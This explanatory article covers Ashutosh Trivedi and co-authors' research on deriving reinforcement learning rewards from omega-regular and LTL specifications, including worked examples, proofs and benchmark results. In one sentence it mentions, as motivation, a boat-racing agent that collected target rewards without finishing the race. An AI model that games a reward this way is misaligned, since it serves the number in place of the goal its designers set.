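# Ashutosh Trivedi on omega-regular objectives and formal specifications for safe reinforcement learning

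## Who is Ashutosh Trivedi, and why replace hand-written rewards?

Ashutosh Trivedi, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, works on formal methods and reinforcement learning. Formal methods are techniques for stating in mathematical logic what a system must do and checking whether it does so. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An engineer usually writes that reward by hand. Since 2018, Trivedi and a steady group of co-authors have worked on an alternative in which the engineer writes the goal in logic or as an automaton (an abstract machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it), and a program works out the reward.

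### Career and collaborators

Trivedi took a doctorate in optimisation and game theory at the University of Warwick and then held research fellowships at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Oxford, according to the biography for *Theoretical Foundations of Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, a departmental talk Trivedi gave at the University of Colorado Boulder. The early papers in the University of Oxford's publication list, *Ashutosh Trivedi*, deal with stochastic games and automata that have clocks. In such problems the analyst normally knows all the probabilities beforehand, and Trivedi turned to learning later. Trivedi's curriculum vitae lists an assistant professorship at IIT Bombay from 2012 to 2015 and a post at Boulder from 2017, with promotion to associate professor in 2023.

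In 2022 the US National Science Foundation gave Trivedi a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty, worth $600,000 over five years. *Regular Reinforcement Learning*, by Dohmen, Perez and colleagues including Trivedi, won a distinguished paper award at the 2024 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). In the paper, the agent learns over whole sets of states at a time. Trivedi also began a Royal Society fellowship at the University of Liverpool in 2024. The host, Schewe, describes their joint project as reinforcement learning for implantable medical devices and dates it from October 2024 to September 2026.

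The same six people recur on the papers about rewards from logic: Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who led. Hahn, Schewe, Somenzi and Wojtczak brought expertise in automata theory and verification. In University of Liverpool's *Sven Schewe*, Schewe says he loves infinite games and "automata over infinite structures", and the group's specifications describe infinite runs. Hahn, now at the University of Twente, had already co-written software that computes how likely a random system is to satisfy a logical property. In 2015 Hahn, Schewe and three others published the automaton construction on which the group's first reward translation is based. Wojtczak is Schewe's colleague at Liverpool. Somenzi and Trivedi are colleagues at Boulder, where they have supervised students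 together.

Perez was one of those students. *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence*, the web page of Trivedi's research group, lists Perez as an undergraduate researcher from the summer of 2018, and their first joint paper is dated 3 October 2018. Perez finished a doctorate in 2025 with a thesis called *Formal Languages and Automata for Reinforcement Learning* and now runs a company called Jazzberry.

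Trivedi's partnership with Alvaro Velasquez is newer and looser. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Alvaro Velasquez*, Velasquez has led programmes at the US defence research agency DARPA on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, and before that oversaw machine intelligence research at a directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory. In DARPA's podcast *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022), Velasquez describes an interest in the intersection of formal language theory and machine learning for sequential decisions, which is close to Trivedi's own field. The two co-wrote a 2024 paper, *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, and since autumn 2023 have jointly advised a doctoral student, Lekai Chen, who works on large language models and formal languages. Velasquez joined the Boulder faculty in 2025.

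### The argument against hand-written rewards

Trivedi has made much the same case in talks, papers and interviews for years. It runs in four steps.

1. A reinforcement learning agent responds only to a number, so someone has to turn what they want into a number.
2. People who do this by hand often get it wrong.
3. Logic can state what they want exactly.
4. A program can then derive the number from the logic, in such a way that the behaviour with the highest expected reward also has the best chance of meeting the requirement.

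Designers of safety-critical systems, at least, should therefore write the requirement and leave the reward to the program.

Trivedi compares reward-based learning to dog training in *Trivedi seeks to democratize artificial intelligence through CAREER award*, a 2022 University of Colorado Boulder article based on an interview. A dog that is rewarded often enough for good behaviour and scolded for bad learns to shake hands. The article then adds its own hypothetical examples of what can go wrong. A trainer who hands out treats at the wrong moment may end up with a dog that barks at the sight of food. A programmer who builds a reward badly might end up with software that damages a power grid, or that discriminates by race in deciding who gets a home loan. The article reports no case in which a reward did either.

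The argument depends most on step 2, which has the least evidence behind it. In the abstract for his talk at University of Colorado Boulder's *Stats, Optimization, and Machine Learning Seminar* (2019), Trivedi gives a reason for expecting errors: often "non-experts have to come up with the requirements", and must translate them into rewards under time pressure. This is plausible, but the abstract gives no figure for how often such rewards fail. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the group's software tool, supports the same claim with two citations, one of them to a blog post. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives a better-known example, a boat-racing game that rewarded the agent for hitting targets but not for finishing the race, on the assumption that it would finish anyway. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan,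 Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which comes from outside the group, also calls reward design tedious and error-prone, and adds that a reward may not capture a complex objective at all.

Steps 3 and 4 have an analogy to go with them. Writing rewards by hand, according to the *Mungojerrie* paper, is like programming in assembly, the low-level language in which a programmer spells out individual machine instructions. Hardly anyone works that way now, because compilers translate from languages that people find easier to read. The group proposes a compiler for goals. A compiler is worth having only if its output does what the source code asks for, and an abstract for a grant to Boulder, which Grantome hosts, sets two such conditions. The translation must be faithful, meaning that more reward goes with a higher probability of satisfying the objective, and it must be effective, meaning that learning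 algorithms can learn from the reward quickly and reliably. (No compiler can tell whether the programmer asked for the right thing, and the same limit applies here.)

In Trivedi's newest statement of the argument, even careful experts, not just hurried non-experts, may fail to write an adequate reward. The abstract for *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture due on 10 December 2026 at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, says that a scalar reward, a single number, may be "an inadequate description" of objectives that involve sequences of events, long-term requirements or safety constraints.

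Trivedi's work reflects a wider interest in how people communicate with machines. On a personal homepage, Trivedi contrasts "principled interaction with AI", meaning ways for humans to convey precise, transparent and verifiable goals and constraints, with the industry's efforts to build artificial general intelligence. The contrast is about what to work on and is not a forecast about general intelligence. The homepage mentions specific systems: a self-driving car that must decide when to brake, a medical device that must decide when to act, and software that predicts whether someone will reoffend. In the 2022 interview, Trivedi also objected that with a neural network "you do not know what has been learned", and worried that AI would stay confined to applications with a lot of capital behind them unless people everywhere got access to it. Both concerns fit the compiler idea, since an outsider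 can read a written specification and a programmer without a large budget can write one.

### The concepts on one example

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical requirement small enough to work through in full. The agent should eventually reach a goal region and stay there, and never enter a trap.

Suppose a robot can be at the start, in a corridor, at the goal or in a trap. At the start, it can wait, go the short way or go the long way. The short way leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and into the trap with probability 0.1. The long way goes through the corridor and always reaches the goal, but one step later. From the trap, the robot reaches the goal on the next step. Once at the goal, it stays there. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a fixed probability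 of each next state for every state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Only two policies are worth comparing here, "short way" and "long way".

A designer could write a reward by hand that gives 1 for every step at the goal. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by λ^t, for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a robot that arrives after one step collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and a robot that arrives after two collects 8.1. The long way is therefore worth 8.1, and the short way is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 8.91. The policy with the highest discounted reward takes the short way and falls into the trap one time in ten.

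The obvious fix is to penalize entering the trap, but the penalty needed depends on the chance of falling in. A penalty of p lowers the expected return of the short way by 0.1 × 0.9 × p, so the long way is better once p exceeds 9. If the chance of falling in were 1 in 100, p would have to exceed 99, and in general, for a chance q, it has to exceed (1 − q)/q. A very large penalty isn't a safe choice either. If someone closes the corridor, leaving only the short way, then with q at 0.1 and a penalty above 99, the best policy is to wait at the start forever, even though setting out would succeed nine times in ten.

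Anyone who knows q can do this calculation. Model-free reinforcement learning is for when q is unknown. The agent learns from the states and rewards it encounters, without estimating the transition probabilities.

A reward with a memory does not remove the difficulty. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* gives the example of a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, where an electrical wire dangles across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by retracing its steps, or it can try to fix it, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but opens a shorter circuit if it succeeds. The example uses a reward machine, a finite automaton that gives rewards depending on the history so far, to reward each completed round. If the four sides are equally long, a round covers six sides on the safe route and four after a successful repair. With a discount factor close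 to 1, the risky policy's expected reward is then about 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2 times that of the safe one, so the agent learns to try to fix the wire. This happens without any mistake in writing the reward, because maximizing expected reward and maximizing the probability of patrolling forever call for different routes in this building.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the designer name the second kind of target directly. Its formulas are true or false of infinite runs. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for time, of which two matter here: F, "at some point from now on", and G, "at every point from now on". The robot's requirement is

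(F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap)

The left half means that from some point on the robot is always at the goal, and the right half means that it is never in the trap. A robot that falls into the trap, climbs out and then stays at the goal satisfies the left half but violates the right. The short way satisfies the whole formula with probability 0.9 and the long way with probability 1. These probabilities don't depend on the discount factor, and there is no fine to tune.

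Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular objective, a yes-or-no property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, but some omega-regular objectives have no LTL formula. An infinite run has no last step at which to decide acceptance, so a Büchi automaton marks some of its transitions as accepting and accepts a run if it can take at least one of them infinitely often.

The robot's objective can be expressed by an automaton with three states, called waiting, committed and failed. The automaton starts in waiting and, while the robot is outside the trap, can either stay in waiting or move to committed. From committed, each step at the goal is an accepting transition back to committed, and a step anywhere else leads to failed. Visiting the trap at any time also leads to failed, which the automaton can never leave. The automaton accepts the runs that avoid the trap and in which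 the robot, from some point on, is always at the goal. The choice of when to move from waiting to committed is nondeterministic. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula, because no finite part of a run determines whether the robot will later leave the goal.

The product MDP connects the automaton to the robot by pairing each robot state with an automaton state, which gives at most 4 × 3 = 12 pairs here. The agent picks the automaton's move along with its own. A robot that came through the corridor can stand at (goal, committed), while one that climbed out of the trap stands at (goal, failed). These are the same state in the original MDP, so a reward that depends only on the robot's position has to treat them alike. They are different states in the product, so a policy for this requirement needs no memory beyond the current pair.

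If the transition probabilities are known, graph algorithms on the product can find the best policy and its probability of success. If they are unknown, the agent has to learn, and a standard algorithm such as Q-learning needs a numerical reward at every step. Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition can lead the agent to prefer an unreliable policy, as Hahn and colleagues show with an example of two policies. The first always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. The second takes one at every step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never takes one. The average reward per step is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, so an agent that maximises average reward would learn the second, which fails half the time.

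## How does a formal specification become a reward, and what does that guarantee?

The first published attempt to derive rewards from omega-regular objectives for model-free learning had this flaw and one more. In 2014 Sadigh, Kim and colleagues combined the MDP with a Rabin automaton, a deterministic automaton with a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, with a penalty for every transition in B, a positive reward for every transition in G, and 0 otherwise. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then for at least one pair the reward-maximising policy does too, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

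Hahn and colleagues refuted this in their 2018 paper with two small grids. One has a start cell, two goal cells next to it, and a forbidden cell in the opposite corner. The agent can rest or go, and going moves it along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p. It must eventually stay in either goal cell forever, without ever entering the forbidden cell. It can easily do this by going once and then resting where it lands.

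The automaton, however, has one pair for each goal cell, and if only one pair is rewarded, the agent earns nothing for reaching the other goal cell. From that unrewarded cell, its next move leads either back to the start or into the forbidden cell. At p = 1/2, its chance x of reaching the rewarded cell satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × x, so x = 2/3. Whichever pair the designer rewards, the agent then fails one time in three at an objective it could meet every time. In general, the chance is 1/(2 − p) for one goal cell and 1/(1 + p) for the other.

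The other grid needs only one pair, with B empty, so there is no wrong pair to pick. It shows the flaw already described. The safe action earns a reward only every other step, while a risky action earns one at every step if it succeeds, so the agent takes the risk whenever the probability of success is above 1/2. The 2014 work still started research on learning from temporal logic, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues acknowledge in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), but they add that nobody had yet found a correct direct translation from Rabin automata to rewards.

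### A target reached by chance

The 2018 paper avoids both problems in four steps.

1. Translate the objective into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton has an initial part without accepting transitions and a final part with no choices left to make. The automaton with the states waiting, committed and failed is of this kind, since its only choice is when to commit.
2. Form the product MDP.
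3. Add a target state. At every accepting transition, the run jumps to the target with probability 1 − ζ and carries on as before with probability ζ.
4. Give a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing for anything else.

A run that satisfies the objective takes infinitely many accepting transitions. The probability of missing the target on the first n of them is ζ^n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the run reaches the target with probability 1. A run that fails the objective takes only finitely many accepting transitions, but it may still reach the target on one of them. The reward can therefore overvalue a policy but never undervalue it.

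The overvaluation is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states it never leaves. Some optimal policy always depends only on the current product state. There are finitely many such policies, so the best success probability among them exceeds the next best by some gap δ > 0. Once ζ is close enough to 1 that (1 − ζ)f is less than δ for every such policy, the overvaluation is too small to rank a worse policy first, and the policy most likely to reach the target is also the one most likely to satisfy the objective.

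Suppose action a leads through 10 accepting transitions and then fails forever, while action b succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes no accepting transitions when it fails. Their true values are 0 and 0.9. The learner values b correctly, but it values a at 1 − ζ^10. This is 0.97 at ζ = 0.7, so the learner wrongly picks a, and 0.096 at ζ = 0.99, so it picks b. The learner switches to b at about ζ = 0.79, but the bound from the proof, 10(1 − ζ) < 0.9, guarantees that choice only for ζ above 0.91.

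If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because any policy that sometimes fails the objective also sometimes misses the target. Hahn and colleagues tested this in practice on a 41-state model called "deferred". Action a leads through a chain of accepting transitions to failure, while action b leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to certain success. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each of many values of ζ. At low values, it rated the two actions as equally good, and mixing them gave a success probability of 0.5. As ζ rose, the probability jumped to 1. Low values failed because misses were too rare. With ζ at 0.5, a run has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the target twenty times in a row, so 20,000 episodes will rarely include such a run.

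"Deferred" was one of 21 test models, which had between 3 and 122 states, with automata of up to 25 states. A model checker with full access to the MDP confirmed that the learner reached the best possible success probability in all of them, including both grids where the Rabin rewards fail. But the models are small, and in 19 of the 21 the best probability is 1, the case in which the choice of ζ matters least.

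### Automata that suit a learner

When the agent makes the automaton's choices, the best probability of accepting in the product can be lower than the best probability of satisfying the objective. For example, an automaton might accept every infinite sequence of a's and b's but require a correct prediction of the next letter at each move. If a fair coin supplies the letters, every sequence satisfies the objective, but the probability of predicting correctly forever is 0. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call an automaton good for MDPs if the two best probabilities are equal in every finite MDP. Deterministic automata have this property, and so do the usual limit-deterministic ones.

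An automaton can pass this test and still be hard to learn with. A model checker has the whole MDP and can work backwards from success, so extra options make little difference to it. A learning agent works forwards and starts by choosing at random. If success takes five correct choices among 16 options each, random play finds the right sequence about once in a million attempts. With two options each, it takes about 32 attempts. Limit-deterministic automata tend to have many options because the one jump into the final part selects a set of states, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the size of the original automaton. The group's slim automata have at most two successors for each state and letter. One test used a model of a counter running down from 12 to 0, for which the slim automaton had 275 states and the limit-deterministic one had 7. With the same settings, the agent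 learned the best policy with the slim automaton but failed to with the limit-deterministic one.

Learning also depends on when the automaton allows the agent to commit. In another test, the agent removes chocolates from five boxes, and from some point on the total must stay odd. The agent can achieve this by emptying a box and then picking from that box forever. While it is still removing chocolates, the total is odd at every other step, so an automaton that allows commitment at the first odd number makes it easy for the agent to commit too early. The agent learned reliably with the slim automaton, which allows commitment only after two odd numbers in a row.

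It also helps if the automaton lets the learner undo a wrong choice. In their paper on the software tool Mungojerrie, Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for the same formula on a model designed to mislead the learner for a long time before the true pattern appears. After 2,000 episodes, the automaton that allows wrong choices to be undone reliably led to a policy that always succeeds, while the other mostly led to policies that succeed half the time.

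These advantages can require many more states. Schewe and Tang (2023), in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*, give nondeterministic automata with n + 2 states for which every equivalent good-for-MDPs automaton needs at least 2^n, and the slim construction can turn n states into 3^n. Often no construction is necessary. When Hahn and colleagues ran 1,000 random LTL formulas through a general-purpose translator, 315 came out as deterministic automata, and the group proved that another 115 were already good for MDPs. *Word Automata with Limited Nondeterminism*, a 2026 survey by Li, Paul, Schewe and colleagues, describes recent work that shrinks good-for-MDPs automata before they are combined with the MDP, because extra automaton states multiply the size of the product.

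### Rewards that come sooner

The target construction is faithful, but the agent gets no reward until the run reaches the target, which takes a successful run an average of 100 accepting transitions when ζ = 0.99. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) derived two rewards that come earlier and keep the policies ranked in the same order.

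The dense total reward keeps the target but gives 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run jumps. A run enters the target at most once, and each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ. The probability of reaching the target is therefore 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions, or

expected total reward = (probability of reaching the target) / (1 − ζ).

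Dividing every policy's value by the same constant doesn't change how the policies rank. In the example with ζ = 0.99, action b is now worth 0.9/0.01 = 90 and action a is worth about 9.6.

The ζ-biased discount removes the target. The agent gets 1 for its first accepting transition, ζ for the next, then ζ², and so on. The factor ζ^i is the probability that the run would have survived i earlier chances to jump, so the expected reward is the same as before. For example, a is worth 1 + ζ + … + ζ^9, again about 9.6. Unlike in ordinary discounting, only earlier rewards shrink a later one, and waiting does not shrink a reward. Bozkurt and colleagues had proposed a scheme with two interdependent discount factors in 2019, and the group showed that it is equivalent to this one combined with the ordinary discount that Q-learning needs anyway.

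The longer 2020 paper by Hahn and colleagues compares these rewards on 11 models, along with the plain reward of 1 per accepting transition, which is known to be unfaithful. The comparison took 207,900 runs of Q-learning and over 100 days of processor time. For each reward, the group looked for the fastest settings that passed two checks: the learner's own estimate of its reward had to be within 5% of the maximum, and the policy's true success probability within 1% of the best. Four of the models show the pattern (times in seconds):

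| Model | Target only | Dense total | ζ-biased discount | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid5x5 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| windyStoch | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| frozenLarge | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| othergrid6 | 1.17 | 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |

The dense total reward was designed to speed up learning but mostly slowed it down. The number of accepting transitions varies a lot from run to run, and Q-learning, which already tends to overestimate, overestimated the value by a factor of up to about 3.5. The group did not know whether other algorithms would do better. They judged the target reward and the ζ-biased discount about equal. The plain reward produced the right policy on the grid designed to make it fail, but only because learning had not converged to the policy that maximises that reward, which is the wrong one.

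The group ran these experiments in Mungojerrie, a C++ program that reads a finite model and either an automaton or an LTL formula. The user chooses a reward scheme and a learning algorithm, and the program then uses a model checker to compute the learned policy's exact success probability. It also handles two-player stochastic games. The exact check requires a complete model, so it can test reward schemes but gives no assurance about a policy learned in an environment that nobody has modelled.

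### How much experience is enough?

The main objection is that nobody knows when ζ is high enough, because the threshold depends on the gap δ and on the number of accepting transitions a failing run can take. Both depend on probabilities that a model-free learner doesn't know. Setting ζ very close to 1 to be safe makes the target reward rarer and learning slower.

No choice of reward can remove this difficulty. The standard guarantee in learning theory is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ (not the gap above). With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must then return a policy within ε of the best, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an LTL formula allows this guarantee only if a fixed finite number of steps always decides whether a run satisfies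 it. "Reach the goal within ten steps" meets this condition, but "never enter the trap" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows why with an example from Alur and colleagues (2022). An agent has to stay in its initial state forever. One action always keeps it there, and another makes it leave with probability p at each step. Repeating the safe action succeeds with probability 1, while repeating the risky one succeeds with probability 0, however small p is. The agent can't tell the two apart until it sees the risky action make it leave. If p is 1 in 1,000, there is still a 5% chance that it won't see this in 3,000 tries. For any number of tries fixed in advance, p can be so small that the agent will probably never see it. Average reward has the same weakness, so the problem comes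 from judging behaviour over an infinite future rather than from using logic.

Alur and colleagues also showed that no translation of reachability goals into discounted rewards preserves the best policies in every MDP, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which guarantees a suitable ζ for each MDP, but it means that choosing ζ requires knowing something about the MDP.

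One way to address this is to make the required knowledge an explicit parameter, which Perez and colleagues call the ε-recurrence time T. For a given policy, it is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of some inescapable set twice. The T of an MDP is the largest value over all memoryless policies. In the slipping example, T grows as p shrinks, so it measures what makes the problem hard. Their model-based algorithm estimates the transition probabilities. It treats any action tried fewer than k times as a sure success, which leads the agent to explore unfamiliar parts of the MDP. It stops when the policy with the best estimated performance can no longer reach any such part within T steps. The number of samples needed is polynomial once T counts as an input.

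A polynomial number of samples can still be very large. On a grid whose product has 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, the formula for k gives about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The run took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees a policy within 6ε of the best, which here means a success probability at most 0.3 below it. The policies were optimal in every run that Perez and colleagues observed, and they suspect that k is larger than necessary. The more serious limitation is that someone has to supply T. A bound on T follows from the smallest transition probability, but that probability is usually unknown too, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

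The other reply is to change the logic. Trivedi, Perez, Somenzi, Alur and two others studied discounted LTL in 2023, following earlier work by Littman and colleagues. Discounting makes the far future count for less, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in a policy's value. But it also changes what the formula means. In a simple form of discounting, the requirement might have a 1 in 100 chance of lapsing after each step. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step then satisfies "always stay" with probability 0.9999, where the original formula gives it 0. Whether this is acceptable depends on the application. For a device with a ten-year life, it may be closer to what the designer wants. But the designer has to choose a discount factor again, and avoiding that kind of choice was one of the attractions of LTL.

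More recent work sets no deadline and studies whether the learner eventually converges. In 2024, Le and colleagues translated LTL objectives into average reward and showed that a learner's success probability can converge to the best possible for any LTL objective. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger result for reachability, the goal of getting to a given set of states. This result covers the core of the general problem, because satisfying any omega-regular objective reduces to reaching the states from which success is certain. Identifying those states requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities.

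At stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k. It collects enough samples that, if the assumption holds, its policy is within 1/2^k of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. The assumption eventually becomes true, and the permitted error eventually falls below the gap between the best and second-best policies, so any policy within that error is optimal. Because the failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies.

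On nine standard benchmarks, the policies became optimal at stage 2 in the median case. The algorithm's bounds on the success probability took far longer to tighten, until around stage 16 on one benchmark, so a user relying on them would have waited long after the policy was optimal. Nobody can predict the stage at which the errors stop without knowing the smallest probability and the gap. The method also builds a model of the MDP, whereas Trivedi's group set out in 2018 to provide a model-free method. Palasamudram and colleagues leave a model-free version of theirs to future work.

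## How far does the method extend beyond one agent with one yes-or-no goal?

The experiments with the ζ construction relied on episodes. The program regularly returned the agent to the start, so a bad run did no lasting harm. Trivedi and various co-authors have since dropped, mostly one at a time, the assumptions that the agent is regularly reset, that it has a single yes-or-no goal, that it has no opponent, and that the environment is an ordinary finite MDP.

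### Learning without resets

A process controller or a monitoring robot may have only one lifetime in which to learn. Resets also suit omega-regular objectives poorly, because these objectives are defined over infinite runs and an episode is finite. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022) therefore set out to learn from one uninterrupted run. They also replaced discounted reward with the average reward per step, because discounting captures long-run behaviour only when the discount factor is very close to 1, and the standard algorithms become slow and unstable at such values.

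An agent can't learn from a single run in which one mistake is final. Kazemi and colleagues therefore assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. But even then, the automaton can make a mistake irreversible. For example, the objective (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a) requires that, from some point on, a either always holds or never holds. Its automaton has to guess which, and the guess can't be undone. An agent that guesses "always" never finds out how the other guess would have gone, even if it can move freely between states where a holds and states where it doesn't.

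The solution lets the agent restart the automaton without restarting the environment. The reward machine has the same states as the automaton, plus a reset action that leads from any state to the initial one. It gives a reward of 1 for an accepting transition, a negative reward c for a reset, and 0 for anything else. The product is then communicating again, because from any pair of states the agent can return to the environment's initial state, reset the automaton, and go on to any pair that was originally reachable.

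A reset discards the automaton's record of the past, so the method only works for specifications that don't depend on it. These are called absolute liveness specifications, and a run that satisfies one still does so after any finite beginning is added. "Eventually reach the goal and stay there" is an absolute liveness specification, but "never enter the trap" is not, because the added beginning could pass through the trap. The method therefore can't handle the robot's full requirement from the first section. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in the extended version, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, that putting "eventually" in front of any satisfiable formula turns it into an absolute liveness specification. But the robot's requirement would then allow any finite number of falls into the trap, which makes this a poor substitute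 for most safety requirements.

The penalty c has to be large enough. A policy that forever resets in a fraction p of all steps can earn at most pc + (1 − p) per step. With one reset every 50 steps and c = −1, this bound is 0.96, which may be more than the reward of a policy that satisfies the objective but rarely takes accepting transitions. With c = −50, the bound is −0.02, while a policy that stops resetting earns at least 0. An optimal policy therefore resets only finitely often if c is below −1/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on the reset frequency of all memoryless policies that reset forever.

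If an optimal policy has a positive average, every part of the product where its run can settle must yield that same average, because otherwise the agent could leave a worse part for a better one. Each part therefore contains an accepting transition, and the run satisfies the objective with probability 1. In a communicating MDP, the best probability for an absolute liveness specification is always 0 or 1. Like the threshold for ζ, the threshold for c depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know. In the experiments, −1 was enough for most models, but one needed −150.

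For the learning itself, Kazemi and colleagues used Differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm that keeps a running estimate r of the best average reward. After each step it computes

reward − r + (best value in the next state) − (value of the action just taken)

and moves both r and the value of that action a little in the direction of the result. Subtracting r keeps the values finite without a discount factor.

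They tested ten models with 4 to 2,592 states. In the first test nobody reset the environment, and each method ran for 10 million steps with each of 200 randomly drawn settings per model. On many of the models, no setting worked for the ζ construction or for Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors. The average-reward method had at least some settings on every model that led to a success probability of 1. In the second test, the two older methods were free to reset the environment, and the researchers tuned all three by hand. Four of the ten models show the range (learning times in seconds):

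| Model | Product states | Average reward, no resets | ζ construction, with resets | Two discount factors, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was the fastest on three models and the slowest on three, including the two largest. Its advantage is that it works when resets are impossible. Kazemi and colleagues also take the results as support for average reward over discounting in tasks that never end, but the older methods in the first test lacked both the average reward and the option of resetting the automaton. Testing a discounted learner with that option would have shown which of the two made the difference.

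The 2026 version also covers weakly communicating MDPs, which may have additional states that every run eventually leaves for good. For these MDPs, a run that satisfies the specification must still satisfy it after steps are removed from its start, as well as after steps are added there. "Visit a infinitely often" meets this requirement, but "eventually visit a" does not, because the only visit to a might be among the removed steps.

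### Average reward for every omega-regular objective

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), Le, Wagner and colleagues, who are not part of Trivedi's group, removed the restrictions on both the objective and the MDP. They first prove that rewards attached to the environment's transitions can't be enough. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that does so and a car that never goes there get the same long-run average reward, because a single visit doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps, even though only the first car meets the objective.

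The reward therefore needs memory. In their translation, the reward machine stores the automaton state and every transition of the product that the agent has taken. It uses this record to compute which parts of the product the agent could stay in forever while satisfying the objective. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it is in such a part and takes the prescribed action in each state. The record may lack a rare transition that leads out of the part. If the agent stays there, that transition will eventually occur with probability 1, and the machine then corrects the rewards.

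Unlike ζ and c, this reward has no parameter that depends on unknown probabilities. It pays for this with an enormous memory. A product with 12 states and 3 actions has 12 × 3 × 12 = 432 conceivable transitions, and hence 2^432 possible records. (If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one state more than the automaton.)

To learn from the reward, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. The k-th has discount factor 1 − 1/k, permitted error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². By the same reasoning as for Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm, every policy learned after some point is optimal. This result settled two open problems that Alur and colleagues posed in 2022. It shows what is possible in principle, but Le and colleagues report no experiments, and there is no way to tell when the learned policies have become optimal. Kazemi and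 colleagues cover far fewer objectives, but their reward machine is no larger than the automaton, and they have learned with it on a product with 15,000 states.

### A requirement and a reward together

Many tasks have a requirement the agent must meet and a quantity, such as time or energy, it should then optimise. Hahn and colleagues introduced omega-regular reward machines for such tasks in 2023. These are reward machines in which some transitions are also marked as accepting. The agent should first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it should choose one with the highest discounted reward.

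The definition rules out every policy whose probability of satisfying the requirement is below the best achievable, however high its expected reward. It does not adjust the rewards of individual runs that violate the requirement. If the best achievable probability is 0.9, the rewards collected in the 10% of runs that fail still count towards the policy's expected reward.

There may be no best policy. Suppose the agent writes an endless string of a's and b's, earns 1 for each a, and has to write infinitely many b's. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless string of only a's would be worth 100. The agent can come within 1 of this by writing 459 a's before switching to b's, and it can always come closer by waiting longer. An almost optimal policy may therefore delay meeting the requirement for a very long time, which few designers would want.

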